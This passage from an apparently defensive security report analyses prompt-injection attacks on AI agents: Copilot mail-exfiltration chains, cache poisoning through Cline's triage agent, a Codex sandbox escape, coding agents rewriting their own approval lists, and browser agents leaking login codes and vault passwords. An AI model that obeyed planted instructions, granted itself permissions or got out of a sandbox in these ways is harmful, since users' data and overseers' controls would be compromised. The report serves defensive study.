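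Ravia would instead keep email from outside the organization apart from internal data. In what Ravia calls a "scope violation", an outside email causes the model to use internal data, which makes the model a confused deputy. Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot answer from internal sources by default and bring in outside mail only when the user asks for it. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. But a salesperson who explicitly asks Copilot to compare a new customer's email with an internal price list needs both at once, and is exposed again.

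The other explanation is that the outgoing channel was at fault. An employee needs Copilot to read mail but rarely needs its answers to load images from unknown servers, so closing that channel would barely affect the employee's work. It would also have protected every document in the mailbox without anyone having to decide which ones a question required. Willison (2025) saw EchoLeak as another case of the lethal trifecta. On that view, the useful question is which of the three parts a company can remove most easily and reliably.

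Closing the outgoing channel looks like the better way to prevent data theft in the business product. This is harder in the consumer product, because fetching web pages is one of its features and CoSnitch used that function to send data out. Closing channels also doesn't prevent harm that stays inside the system. Varonis showed in its CoSnitch work that a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory when a user asked Copilot to summarize it. Those instructions would affect later conversations until the user deleted them. In one example, they led Copilot to present a known software vulnerability as no risk.

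Reddy and Gujral compare the two approaches in a table of defenses against the steps of EchoLeak. They mark defaulting to internal sources as failing to stop zero-click theft, and tighter lists of permitted servers as succeeding. The table is weak evidence for closing channels. It conflicts with their own statement that excluding outside mail defeats EchoLeak, and they describe its check marks as coverage "in our tests" but write elsewhere that they ran no experiments. Microsoft also already had a list of permitted servers when Aim Labs got through it. Reddy and Gujral recommend allowing only a company's own servers where the application needs them, but Microsoft could still have allowed Teams under that rule.

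### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft has disclosed little about its repairs. Reddy and Gujral report that after EchoLeak it began removing the overlooked type of link and embedded images from incoming outside content, which narrows a channel. They also mention reports of new options to keep Copilot from using external communications in certain contexts. These options limit what Copilot reads, though in Ravia's sense of separating outsiders' mail from internal data, and companies presumably have to turn them on.

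Microsoft wrote only that it had "fully mitigated" SearchLeak and that customers did not need to do anything. It did not say whether it had changed how links are handled, when the output filter runs or how Bing's image search works, though any one of these changes would have broken the chain. Details of the CoSnitch fix are missing too. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* speculates that Microsoft told Copilot to stop explaining its own safeguards, because the researchers had found the flaw partly by questioning Copilot about them. Such an instruction would make similar flaws harder to find but would not have fixed this one.

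All three ReLeak attacks began when Copilot retrieved an email and followed instructions in it, but they differed in how they sent data out. A single fix to the step they shared might have stopped all three. Microsoft issued patches on three dates over two months, which suggests that it blocked each way of sending data out separately, although it could also have released one redesign in stages. Neither Microsoft nor the researchers report any reduction in how much of an employee's own mail and files Copilot may search.

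### Repairing one channel at a time

In June 2025, Ravia published the list of servers from which Copilot's page could load images. It had more than two dozen entries, including Bing. Microsoft had by then closed the route through Teams. A year later, SearchLeak used Bing. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) describes one attack that also sent data out through an image request via Bing. Microsoft did not patch any of the ReLeak attacks until 17 September 2026, more than three months after it had declared SearchLeak fully mitigated. Some route through Bing therefore seems to have survived the SearchLeak repair, though it may not have been the same function.

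This is good evidence that blocking one route leaves others open. A list of trusted servers controls where a browser sends its request, but not what the trusted server does next, so a single listed service that fetches outside addresses can make the whole list ineffective. Varonis therefore advises companies to review every permitted domain for such services. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports the conclusion of Cato's researchers that "too little progress has been made".

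The dates and products don't support The Next Web's suggestion that each attack bypassed protections the previous fix was supposed to establish. EchoLeak and Reprompt affected different products, and Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, before Microsoft had patched Reprompt. None of the researchers showed that a repaired route had reopened. Microsoft had fixed each flaw by the time the details came out, and nobody has reported an attack that used any of them. That record covers only the flaws that researchers found and chose to report.

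The number of disclosures is also a poor measure of how safe Copilot is, because it partly reflects how many people are looking. Microsoft 365 Copilot received at least four other catalogue entries for leaks through command injection in spring 2026. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) and *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) cover two from March, and *CVE-2026-26164* (2026) and *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) cover two from May. All four list the flaw as fixed and not exploited. None explains how the data would have left Copilot, so they do not help decide between the two explanations.

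The recurrence also does not show that narrower reading rights would have worked better, since Microsoft has not tried them on this product in any published test. It is evidence against blocking routes out one at a time as researchers find them. A company could instead send all outgoing requests through a single checkpoint that blocks anything not approved. Reddy and Gujral propose a version of this for images, in which a proxy loads only addresses that carry a valid signature. ReLeak suggests that covering only images would be too narrow, because Cato also got data out through a saved-file link and through code. The code ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that Microsoft had documented as blocking outbound traffic, but AIAIAI.FYI reports that the block failed.

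## Cline's issue-sorting agent and the compromised publishing token

The attacks on Copilot and GitHub's agents extracted private data, but in February 2026 an outsider altered Cline, an open-source AI coding agent that programmers use from the command line or inside an editor such as VS Code. On 17 February, the outsider published an unauthorized version of the command-line program, and for about eight hours anyone who installed it also got a second AI agent they had not asked for. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) attributes the incident to a weakness in a third agent, which the company had set up to sort bug reports.

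### An agent with modest rights

On 21 December 2025, Cline added an automated job that ran Anthropic's Claude whenever someone opened an issue in Cline's public repository. To save the maintainers work, Claude was to analyze the issue and give a first response. The developers set the job to accept issues from any GitHub user and gave Claude a shell, so it could run any command on the machine that hosted the job. The job inserted the issue's title directly into Claude's instructions, so a stranger could write part of them.

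In *Clinejection* (2026), Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found this weakness, describes testing it on a copy of the repository. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the planted instruction in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many there were.

The job's listed permissions let its GitHub token read the repository and write to issues, but not change code. The only secret the job could access directly was its Claude API key. On those permissions alone, it nearly satisfied Meta's Rule of Two. It read untrusted input and could change issues, but the code was public and there was little else to protect. A reviewer might reasonably have expected an attack to cause nothing worse than strange issue comments and a large Anthropic bill.

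### What the list left out

Software companies release new versions through a build pipeline, a series of automated jobs that fetch the outside libraries a program needs, then assemble, test and publish it. GitHub calls this kind of automation a workflow and runs it on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine. Microsoft notes that a runner may receive cloud credentials and package publishing tokens, depending on the configuration. Cline had workflows that published a trial version every night. They held tokens for two stores that distribute editor extensions and for npm, the registry from which JavaScript programmers install packages.

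The issue-sorting job ran without these tokens on a separate machine, which GitHub discarded afterwards. But the job and the nightly release shared a cache. Fetching the same libraries for every run is slow, so GitHub lets one run save them and a later run restore them. GitHub's *Dependency caching* explains that runs on the same branch, or line of a project's development, share a cache whichever workflow they belong to. Both of Cline's workflows ran on the main branch.

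Khan adds that a workflow can write to the cache even if its configuration never mentions caching, so nobody reading the file that defined Cline's issue sorter would have seen this permission. The nightly workflow also could not detect a change to the cache, because cache contents are not signed or verified, according to GitHub's *cache action usage*.

An attacker who got Claude to run commands could therefore replace the cached libraries with altered ones. The next nightly release would restore the altered libraries and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens. GitHub does not let a run overwrite an existing cache entry, but Cline acknowledges that an attacker could first cause GitHub to delete the genuine entries.

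In effect, the agent had permission to choose code that the release workflow would run. Nobody had granted or listed this permission, but it followed from the agent's ability to write to a place that a more powerful program read from. The nightly workflow was like Hardy's compiler, because it had the authority to publish and used it on files whose origin it could not determine. That step involved no language model, so a more careful model could not have helped once the altered files were in place. The documentation for GitHub's code scanner describes this technique as a known way to move from low-privileged to high-privileged workflows.

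Willison (2026) attributes the sharing to the two workflows using the same name for a cache entry. Khan's account suggests that the name mattered less than that, because someone who can run commands can save files under any name. Renaming the entries would therefore not have separated the workflows.

The tokens for nightly versions could also be used to publish production versions. Khan found that the two extension stores tie a token to the publisher, not to a particular extension. npm can tie a token to one package, but Cline published its nightly and production versions as the same package. After Khan's disclosure, Cline pointed out that production releases had required a maintainer's approval. The production workflow also never restored the cache. Neither precaution would have stopped someone with a nightly token from publishing a production version from their own computer.

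### From the first report to the unauthorized release

Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. Khan sent follow-up emails on 8 January and 7 February and messaged Cline's chief executive on 18 January, but received only what looked like an automatic ticket number. Khan published the findings on 9 February, 39 days after the first report, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

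Cline then began replacing every credential an attacker might have obtained. It replaced the tokens for the extension stores, but for npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked npm's management page for the organization, which did not list the exposed token and showed no active ones.

On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email whose sender claimed to have working Cline credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the extension stores. Khan forwarded this further warning to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens.

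At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0. StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm, flagged the release 14 minutes later. The release came from an ordinary user account, while Cline's earlier releases had come from an automated pipeline (Likhith, 2026, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*). Cline published a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. and marked version 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30 a.m., according to the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026).

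### How much harm the release did

The release differed from the previous one only in its version number and one added instruction, which installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source agent that people run on their own machines, often with access to the terminal and the whole disk. Cline's editor extensions were not affected, and the company found no sign that anyone had taken user data.

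The advisory rates the severity as low, and Cline writes that OpenClaw poses no security risk. Likhith disagrees, because OpenClaw can keep running in the background after the user removes Cline, with access to whatever credentials the user has. A commenter on LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) objects that OpenClaw does nothing until someone gives it a key for a language model, which the release apparently did not do.

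The low rating fairly describes the known harm to users but understates the access the attacker had. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) points out that the same added instruction could have installed a program that steals passwords.

The often-repeated figure of about 4,000 downloads comes from Likhith. LWN's headline, taken from another company's blog, gives it as 4,000 developer machines, but build servers also download packages, and one machine may download a package several times. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) quotes an estimate of around 90,000 downloads of the Cline package a week. At that rate, about 4,300 would fall in any eight hours, so the 4,000 figure probably reflects ordinary traffic and does not establish how many people ended up with OpenClaw.

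### How the token was probably stolen

Cline confirms that the weakness existed and that a third party used its compromised npm token. Its post-mortem explains how an attacker could have used an issue to reach the token but does not trace the actual theft. SafeDep writes that the exact method "has not been publicly confirmed". The Hacker News (2026) describes the route through the cache and says "this is exactly what happened", which goes further than the evidence.

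Still, the circumstantial evidence for that route is strong. Khan had been watching Cline's public build records and noticed odd failures in the nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February. The failures showed signs of a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had published earlier. Khan concluded that someone had apparently tampered with the cache, most likely through the issue sorter, but could not confirm how they got in.

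Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January. The issue's title contained planted instructions much like Khan's. The account that opened the issue closed it about five minutes later and changed the title to "user error".

If Bargury is right, Khan's public disclosure did not cause the attack, because the issue appeared 12 days before the disclosure. Khan's testing may have caused it, because Khan tried out the weakness on a copy of the repository that was then public, and Bargury believes that the attacker found the method there. Khan confirmed that the copy had been public "until recently". When the issue appeared, Cline had already had the private report for nearly four weeks, so a prompt response would have fixed the weakness before anyone is known to have tried to exploit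 it.

There is no available record of what ran on Cline's machines, because the attacker deleted the scripts that the issue led to and Bargury could not recover them. Bargury is highly confident that the same person opened the issue, stole the credentials and published the release, but the evidence for this is mainly the order of events. About three weeks passed between the issue and the release, which is long enough for someone else to have obtained the token. Bargury also thinks the attacker was a bug hunter, because the release was harmless and the same account had recently probed a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. That is plausible, though publishing an unauthorized release would be an unusual way to report a bug.

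### What each repair cuts

Cline announced several changes, which act at different points in the probable chain.

| Cline's repair | Link it cuts |
|---|---|
| Removed the issue-sorting agent; any future automation will be read-only and have no shell | From planted text to commands on a runner |
| Removed the cache from every workflow that handles publishing credentials | From the issue sorter to the release workflow |
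| Stopped using long-lived tokens for npm | From a theft in January to a release in February |
| Tests whether an old credential still works after replacing it | From a mistaken deletion to a usable token |

Either of the first two would have stopped the attack if it took the probable route. Both would also cause little disruption. An agent does not need a shell to sort bug reports, and Khan had suggested that Cline could keep the agent if it limited Claude to reading files and a few necessary GitHub commands. Doing without the cache makes each release a few minutes slower.

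The third repair is npm's trusted publishing. A conventional publishing token is a long password that works until somebody revokes it. Under trusted publishing, the release workflow stores no password. Each time it runs, GitHub issues a signed statement identifying the workflow and its repository. npm checks this statement against details the package's owner registered beforehand, then grants a credential that soon expires. A credential copied in January would have been useless by February, and Cline would have had no old npm token that it could forget to revoke.

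According to Likhith, Cline's earlier legitimate releases had already used trusted publishing. The stolen token was therefore a second way to publish that Cline had left open. If so, the improvement was mainly in making short-lived credentials the only way to publish, rather than in adopting them. Cline says it has done this for npm, but its post-mortem does not mention a similar change for the extension stores. Its list of repairs also omits Khan's suggestion to publish nightly versions under separate names, with credentials that work only for those versions.

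Short-lived credentials do little against an attacker whose code is running in the release workflow, because that code can publish while the credential is valid. The same limit applies to provenance, the signed record Cline now attaches to each version to show which source code and workflow run produced it. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions of another npm package, all with valid provenance. Trusted publishing can also have its own flaws, such as one that affected more than 1,500 packages, reported by Adebayo (2026) in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*. A project that adopts these measures still has to keep strangers' files out of its release workflow.

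GitHub has since made that easier. In June, it announced in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) that a run an outsider can trigger may now read the main branch's cache but usually not write to it. Runs started by a code change or a schedule can still write to the cache, but runs started by opening an issue cannot. An agent configured like Cline's could therefore no longer replace the libraries that a nightly release restores. GitHub later added a setting called cache-mode, which lets developers specify the cache access of each workflow or job explicitly instead of leaving it hidden.

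The June change stops a few legitimate workflows from saving files to the cache, so their owners must set up a separate trusted workflow to do it. But it also protects projects whose developers have never heard of cache poisoning, which Cline's own repairs could not do.

### A sandbox that did not contain Codex

*Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes a similar weakness in the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The two researchers, from the security company Depi, disclosed it in November 2026, nine months after Cline removed its agent. A workflow in the repository used Codex to suggest labels for new issues. As at Cline, any GitHub user could trigger the workflow, and the text of the issue went into the agent's instructions.

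Unlike Cline, OpenAI ran its agent, Codex, in a sandbox that restricted its access to the network, to files and to other programs on the machine. Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* ("The Codex sandbox did not hold the AI agent"), reports that the workflow's GitHub tokens were not in the agent's environment either. But the program that managed the job held them in memory on the same machine, and the sandbox failed to keep the agent out of that memory. The agent obtained two tokens this way in Depi's tests. In Cline's case, the connection between the agent and the release workflow had been a shared cache.

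Worty and Madder write that the flaw let them "gain control over the publishing pipeline" for the Codex package on npm, which developers download millions of times a month. Antipov's account supports the narrower claim that Depi ran commands and extracted tokens in its own test environment. Depi did not demonstrate a malicious release of Codex. Its test sandbox let the agent write files, whereas OpenAI's public configuration was read-only. The rest of the chain depended on cache poisoning, which GitHub had restricted in June.

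Depi has therefore shown that the sandbox can fail in one mode, but not that an outsider could have taken over OpenAI's releases. If the whole chain had worked, the attacker could have published a release through trusted publishing, even though it uses short-lived credentials instead of a stored npm token.

Depi reported the flaw to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, a vulnerability-reporting service. According to Antipov, OpenAI corrected the configuration and paid an initial reward of $1,000, with the final amount still under review. Nobody has found evidence that an attacker tampered with the Codex package, and its users do not need to do anything.

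In the public workflow, OpenAI replaced the agent with a plain request to a language model that has no tools for running commands. Cline's first fix was much the same, and neither depends on a stronger sandbox. A stranger's issue may still cause the model to suggest the wrong label, but a maintainer can change it.

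## Coding agents that could change their own permissions

OpenAI could remove the tools from an agent that only labels issues, but a programmer's coding agent needs them to edit files and run commands. It works on the programmer's own computer, usually with the programmer's access rights. Vendors therefore make the agent's software ask for approval before a risky step, such as running a shell command. Constant requests are tiresome, so many products also keep a list of approved commands that the agent can run without asking.

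In several products, the list of approved commands was in an ordinary settings file, which the agent could edit without asking. An injected instruction could therefore make the agent add a command to the list and then run it. The approval software would allow both steps, the first as a routine file edit and the second as an approved command.

The settings often also list the agent's MCP servers. Each entry contains the command that starts the server, so an agent that can add an entry can start any program it chooses. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) calls this privilege escalation because the agent uses a permitted file-writing tool to give itself access to more dangerous tools.

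### Amp and GitHub Copilot

Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, published a report a day on flaws in AI tools in August 2025. His 5 August report, *Amp Code*, on his blog Embrace The Red, covered Sourcegraph's coding agent Amp. According to the report, Amp kept its approved commands and tool servers in the user's personal VS Code settings file. That is normally safer than keeping them with the project, because most agents can write only inside the project folder, but Amp could write outside it without approval.

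Rehberger planted an instruction in a comment in a source file. When a user asked Amp about the file, the agent added a tool server whose start command opened the computer's calculator. Security researchers often use the calculator as harmless proof that they could have run any program. Rehberger found the flaw in early July, and Sourcegraph fixed it within a few days of hearing about it.

Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, published a week after the Amp report, describes CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in Copilot's agent mode in VS Code. The agent could create and change project files without approval, and it saved each change immediately instead of showing it to the developer first. The project's settings file accepted an experimental option that turned off every confirmation. Once the agent had set that option, it could run shell commands and browse the web without approval.

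Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem and fixed it in its August security updates. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had also reported it, and Ari Marzuk seems to have found it in parallel, which suggests it was not hard to find. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 and lists it as not exploited.

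The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, classifies the flaw as command injection, a category for programs that fail to neutralize special characters in a command. That label obscures the cause, which was that the agent had write access to the setting that controlled its own supervision. Cleaning the input would not have helped much, because the planted text could be plain English.

Rehberger also warned Microsoft about other files that the agent could change, including one that defines automatic tasks. Developers often use several agents in one project, so one agent might also edit another's list of approved commands. Microsoft now appears to guard more than one option. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026) report in *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* that by June 2026, VS Code had stopped letting its agent change a project's settings without explicit approval.

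### Kiro, repaired several times

Kiro is an AI code editor from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Rehberger tested it on the day of its release and found both forms of the pattern. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* explains that the agent could edit its list of approved commands and its list of tool servers.

AWS issued a limited fix within three weeks. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges that the flaw affected both of Kiro's modes, Autopilot and Supervised, but promises confirmation of these actions only in Supervised mode. It also says the attack requires local access to the system. Rehberger's account is more convincing on this point, since an outsider only needs to write something that Kiro will read. AWS's own bulletin on a related flaw the following year refers to remote attackers.

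In February 2026, Nicole Fishbein of the security company Intezer and Eran Segal of Kodem Security reported that Kiro could still rewrite the tool-server file. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes a test page that looked like ordinary documentation but contained hidden text. The developer approved only fetching the page, but Kiro then changed the file and started the new server. It sometimes displayed a warning that the tool servers had changed, but loaded them whatever the user answered.

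The attack worked within one or two attempts, but the developer in the demonstration had asked Kiro to fetch the page and follow its instructions. Fishbein suggests that asking for a summary would also be enough. Because that request is much narrower, the attack might succeed less often, but the file would be just as unprotected.

Fishbein ran at least one of the tests in Autopilot mode, the default for projects the user has marked as trusted. The 2026 flaw may therefore be a gap left by the first repair rather than a new mistake, though neither AWS nor Fishbein confirms this.

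The Kiro flaw that became public in August 2026 only partly fits this pattern. Mindgard's *Amazon Kiro IDE Data Exfiltration via Filename Prompt Injection* dates its discovery to December 2025. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) explains that text in a project could make the agent read private data and write it into one of the editor's settings. Another feature then included that setting in a network request, which sent the data out. The attack worked only if the user opened the project in a particular way and sent the agent a message, which could be about anything.

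In this case, the agent edited its configuration but gained no new permission. The flaw is more like the overlooked outgoing channels in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Still, a rule that kept the agent from changing security settings would have stopped the attack.

| Finder | Reported | What the agent could change in Kiro | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger | 15 July 2025 | Approved commands and tool servers | Version 0.1.42, 1 August 2025 (Supervised mode) |
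| Mindgard | 11 December 2025 | A setting used in a network request | Version 0.8.140, January 2026 |
| Kalendarov and colleagues | 2 February 2026 | Tasks that run when a folder opens | Version 0.11 |
| Fishbein and Segal | 11 February 2026 | Tool servers | By 3 April 2026; confirmed in version 0.11.130 |

Accounts differ on whether the last of these has a CVE number. Fishbein writes that Amazon decided not to assign one, while The Hacker News says CVE-2026-10591 covers the tool-server file. AWS's bulletin, *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), credits only Cymulate, where Kalendarov and colleagues work, and gives the tasks file as its example, but its wording is broad enough to include the tool-server file. Either way, the advice is to install version 0.11 or later.

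### The September 2026 flaw was something else

In *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, the security company AIR described a flaw that affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. This flaw differs from the pattern in this section because no agent changed its own permissions and the attack did not need a prompt injection.

Coding agents can install plugins from online marketplaces. A marketplace reviews one version of a plugin and pins it by recording that version's identifier for agents to install. The four agents asked for the pinned version but did not check that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the agent reported a normal installation.

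To fix this, the agent should compare what it received with the pin and stop if they differ. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes by 21 September, but Microsoft had not. Google did not plan a fix because it was retiring Gemini CLI.

The case still matters for permissions because a plugin has all the access of the employee using the agent. It also shows that keeping a policy where the agent can't change it doesn't ensure that the policy is enforced. The marketplace had set the pin where no injected instruction could alter it, but the software responsible for enforcing the pin failed to do so.

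### Policy must lie outside the agent's reach

Amp, Copilot and Kiro all broke the design rule that an agent must not be able to write the policy that governs it. Fishbein argues that the platform itself must enforce the boundary, so that even a model under an attacker's complete control cannot cross it. A person can set the policy, or a model can draft it, as in some systems that check every tool call. But the agent that reads untrusted content should not be able to change it afterwards.

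The rule is useful even without an attacker. Embrace The Red predicts that agents will learn about their own settings from the documentation and approve commands for themselves to finish a task. The rule also adds little work for developers, since they seldom need to change the approved list and can do it by hand.

Identifying which files contain the policy is harder. Suppose the gardening club's agent may run one job, the Saturday routine, without asking. The secretary has locked the file that approves the routine by name, but the steps are in a second file, which the agent edits whenever the watering times change. If a stranger's email persuades the agent to add a step that turns the club's website pink, the agent will run that step on Saturday without asking, even though the approval file hasn't changed.

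Even if Kiro's agent could not change its list of approved commands, it could still have written a task to the tasks file, and the editor would have run that task the next time someone opened the folder. Developers had to mark the folder as trusted before any task could run, but they did this only once, and the agent might read an attacker's text months later. Kiro 0.11 asks the developer before the agent changes the tasks file or similar files.

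A list of protected files can also have gaps. *CVE-2026-25725 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes one in Claude Code. The sandbox made one settings file read-only but failed to protect a second if it did not exist at startup. Code inside the sandbox could create the missing file and add commands to it that would later run outside the sandbox. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.2.

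Checking a file's name may also not reveal what the agent is about to change, because the file could be a symbolic link, which redirects to another file. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found such links could get past approval in six coding assistants.

NVIDIA recommends blocking writes to configuration files wherever they are, as well as all writes outside the project folder. Blocking writes outside the folder would have stopped the attack on Amp but not the one on Copilot, whose settings were inside the project. Even with both measures in place, the agent can still change the project's own code. According to a presentation at the security conference Black Hat (2026), an agent must be able to modify its project to function. The developer will eventually run that project, so an agent that writes code always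 has some influence over what the computer does later.

### Approval lists and operating-system limits

Even a locked list of approved commands can be unreliable, because it usually names only the commands, while the harm may depend on their arguments, as with the file-reading tool in the Pac-Man case. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) describes attacks that misused the arguments of approved commands on three agent platforms. Willison notes that Claude Code's approved commands once included several that look up network addresses, and a lookup can carry data to an outsider.

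The agent's software also has to determine what a command will do before it runs, and shell languages make this difficult. The Black Hat presenters reported 26 command-injection flaws in 16 coding agents. In their Gemini CLI example, the check recognized the first command in a line but missed a second.

An operating system can enforce limits without interpreting the agent's commands. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel, the core of the operating system, allows or refuses the attempt according to preset rules, regardless of how the model worded the command or whether the agent has edited its approved list. NVIDIA's sandbox software, OpenShell, works this way. According to NVIDIA, an administrator lists the folders the agent may read or write, and the kernel blocks everything else. The rules are fixed when the sandbox starts, so changing them requires destroying the sandbox and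 creating another.

This meets the rule about policy much better than a settings file does, but it does not prevent all misuse. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* describes attacks that sent data out of an OpenShell sandbox through approved services. One also altered the agent's own configuration, which changed its later behavior. A kernel can confine an agent to a folder, but if that folder contains the agent's settings and they are writable, the agent can still change them. Sandboxes can also have flaws, as Depi found when Codex's sandbox failed to protect another program's memory.

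Approval lists are more precise than kernel rules about folders. A developer can allow the command that shows a project's history but require approval for the one that publishes it. A folder rule cannot make that distinction, because both commands may use the same files. Strict limits also hinder an agent that has to install a library or contact an unfamiliar server.

Operating-system limits are nevertheless the better protection for an agent that reads untrusted content, because they still apply after the model follows an injected instruction. Willison (2026) agrees with Rehberger that unattended coding agents should run in a container, a virtual machine or an operating-system sandbox, with restricted network access and no access to home directories or cloud credentials. Users can then be asked to approve only the few actions that reach outside that environment, which gives them a better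 chance of noticing something wrong.

A task file that can do little inside the sandbox may run with the developer's full rights when they open the same folder in an ordinary editor. Making such files read-only prevents this, and running the project's code in the sandbox as well limits the harm from any changes to the code.

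## Browser agents that act with the user's logins

An operating-system sandbox can keep a coding agent out of a programmer's private folders, but it does much less to contain an agent that works in a web browser. Most of what a browser agent could damage, such as the user's email, bank account and shared documents, is on other companies' servers. The agent reads web pages, then clicks and types on them for the user. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are browsers built around such an agent, while Anthropic's Claude in Chrome is an extension that users add to a browser they already have.

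### Why the separation between sites does not hold

When a user signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of data that the browser sends with each later request to identify the user. An agent working in that browser can therefore open the user's Gmail without a password. Someone who connects an agent to GitHub has to create a token and choose what it covers, but a browser agent can use every account the user is signed in to.

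Most web pages contain scripts, so browsers have long had to run code written by strangers. Their main protection is the same-origin policy, which prevents a script from one origin from reading data that belongs to another. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an origin as the scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number in a page's address. Under this policy, a gossip site can't read email open in another tab. The policy does not stop a person from copying text from an email into a form, because the person presumably intends to do it.

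A browser agent moves data between sites much as a person does. It reads a page, keeps the contents in its history, goes to another site and types there. No script crosses from one origin to another, so the same-origin policy has nothing to block. An attacker can plant text on the second site that tells the agent to reveal something it read on the first, which a planted script could not obtain.

A browser agent can pass private data from one site to another even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues describe a page that displays part of another site in a frame. If the user asks the agent to summarize everything on the page and type the summary into a box there, the agent may give the framed content to the outer site. They tested five agentic browsers and six language models, pairing ten kinds of page that hold private data with five kinds that could receive it. Most of the pages were artificial.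 Data crossed between origins at what they call "non-trivial" rates, both with and without an attack.

### A Reddit summary in Comet

The browser maker Brave was developing its own agent when it examined Comet. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security*, published on 20 August 2025, describes a user who opened a Reddit post and clicked Comet's button to summarize the page. A comment under the post contained hidden instructions, and Comet gave the page's text to its model without separating it from the user's request.

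The agent looked up the user's email address on their Perplexity account page and had Perplexity send a one-time login code to that address. It read the code in Gmail, where the user was already signed in, and posted the address and code as a reply on Reddit. The attacker could then take over the Perplexity account, although the user had done nothing after clicking the button.

Summarizing a public page requires no account, yet Comet had all three parts of the lethal trifecta when it handled the request. Chaikin and Sahib ask whether a browser needs to be able to open someone's email to summarize a Reddit discussion. They recommend separating agentic browsing from ordinary browsing, checking each proposed action against the user's request, and asking the user before sensitive steps such as sending an email. For the summary button, it would have been simpler, and enough, to send the text to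 a model without tools, as OpenAI later did with its issue labeller.

Perplexity acknowledged the report within two days and issued a fix, which Brave found incomplete the next day. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be gone. After publication, Brave found that Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack and reported it again. Neither company has explained what Perplexity changed. The repeated failures suggest that Comet had become better at detecting the attack but could still open Gmail while summarizing.

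*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, found that Comet did not stop for approval once a task had begun. The survey found no documented third-party safety testing of Comet.

### PleaseFix: local files and a password vault

On 3 March 2026, Zenity (2026), a company that sells security software for AI agents, announced a family of attacks called PleaseFix. The name refers to ClickFix, a trick in which a fake error message persuades a person to run a harmful command. Zenity described two attacks on Comet that both began when a user asked the agent to accept a calendar invitation from an attacker. Zenity calls these attacks "zero-click", although, as with EchoLeak, the user must first give the agent an ordinary task.

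The first attack reached files on the user's computer. Any browser can open local files if the user enters the right address, and Comet's agent could too. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* reports that the invitation led the agent to an outside website and then to the computer's folders, where it opened a file of dummy credentials. The agent sent the contents out by loading a web address that contained them. Comet displayed a warning after the data had left in one run and gave none in another.

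The researchers used two Google accounts of their own and revised the invitation until it worked reliably. A real attacker could rehearse the same way and then need only one attempt against the victim.

Perplexity rated the flaw critical and changed the browser's code so that the agent could not open local files, regardless of the model's output, though the user still could. Four days after the January fix, Zenity Labs found that a different form of address bypassed it. Perplexity issued another patch, which the researchers confirmed on 13 February. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, a later summary, reports a second bypass that also relied on how the address was written.

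The block seems to have depended on recognizing forbidden addresses, and it missed some. The operating-system limits that suit coding agents are harder to apply to browser agents, because the person and the agent share one browser and only the person should be able to open files.

The second attack used 1Password, a password manager that Perplexity had integrated into Comet in September 2025. According to Zenity Labs' second *PerplexedBrowser* report, the 1Password extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and automatically signed the browser in to the user's online vault during that time. The agent opened the vault, revealed a stored username and password, and sent them to the researchers. In a longer version, the agent also changed the account password and copied the Secret Key, an additional code for signing in on a new device. Multi-factor authentication would have prevented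 the attacker from taking over the account, but not from stealing individual passwords.

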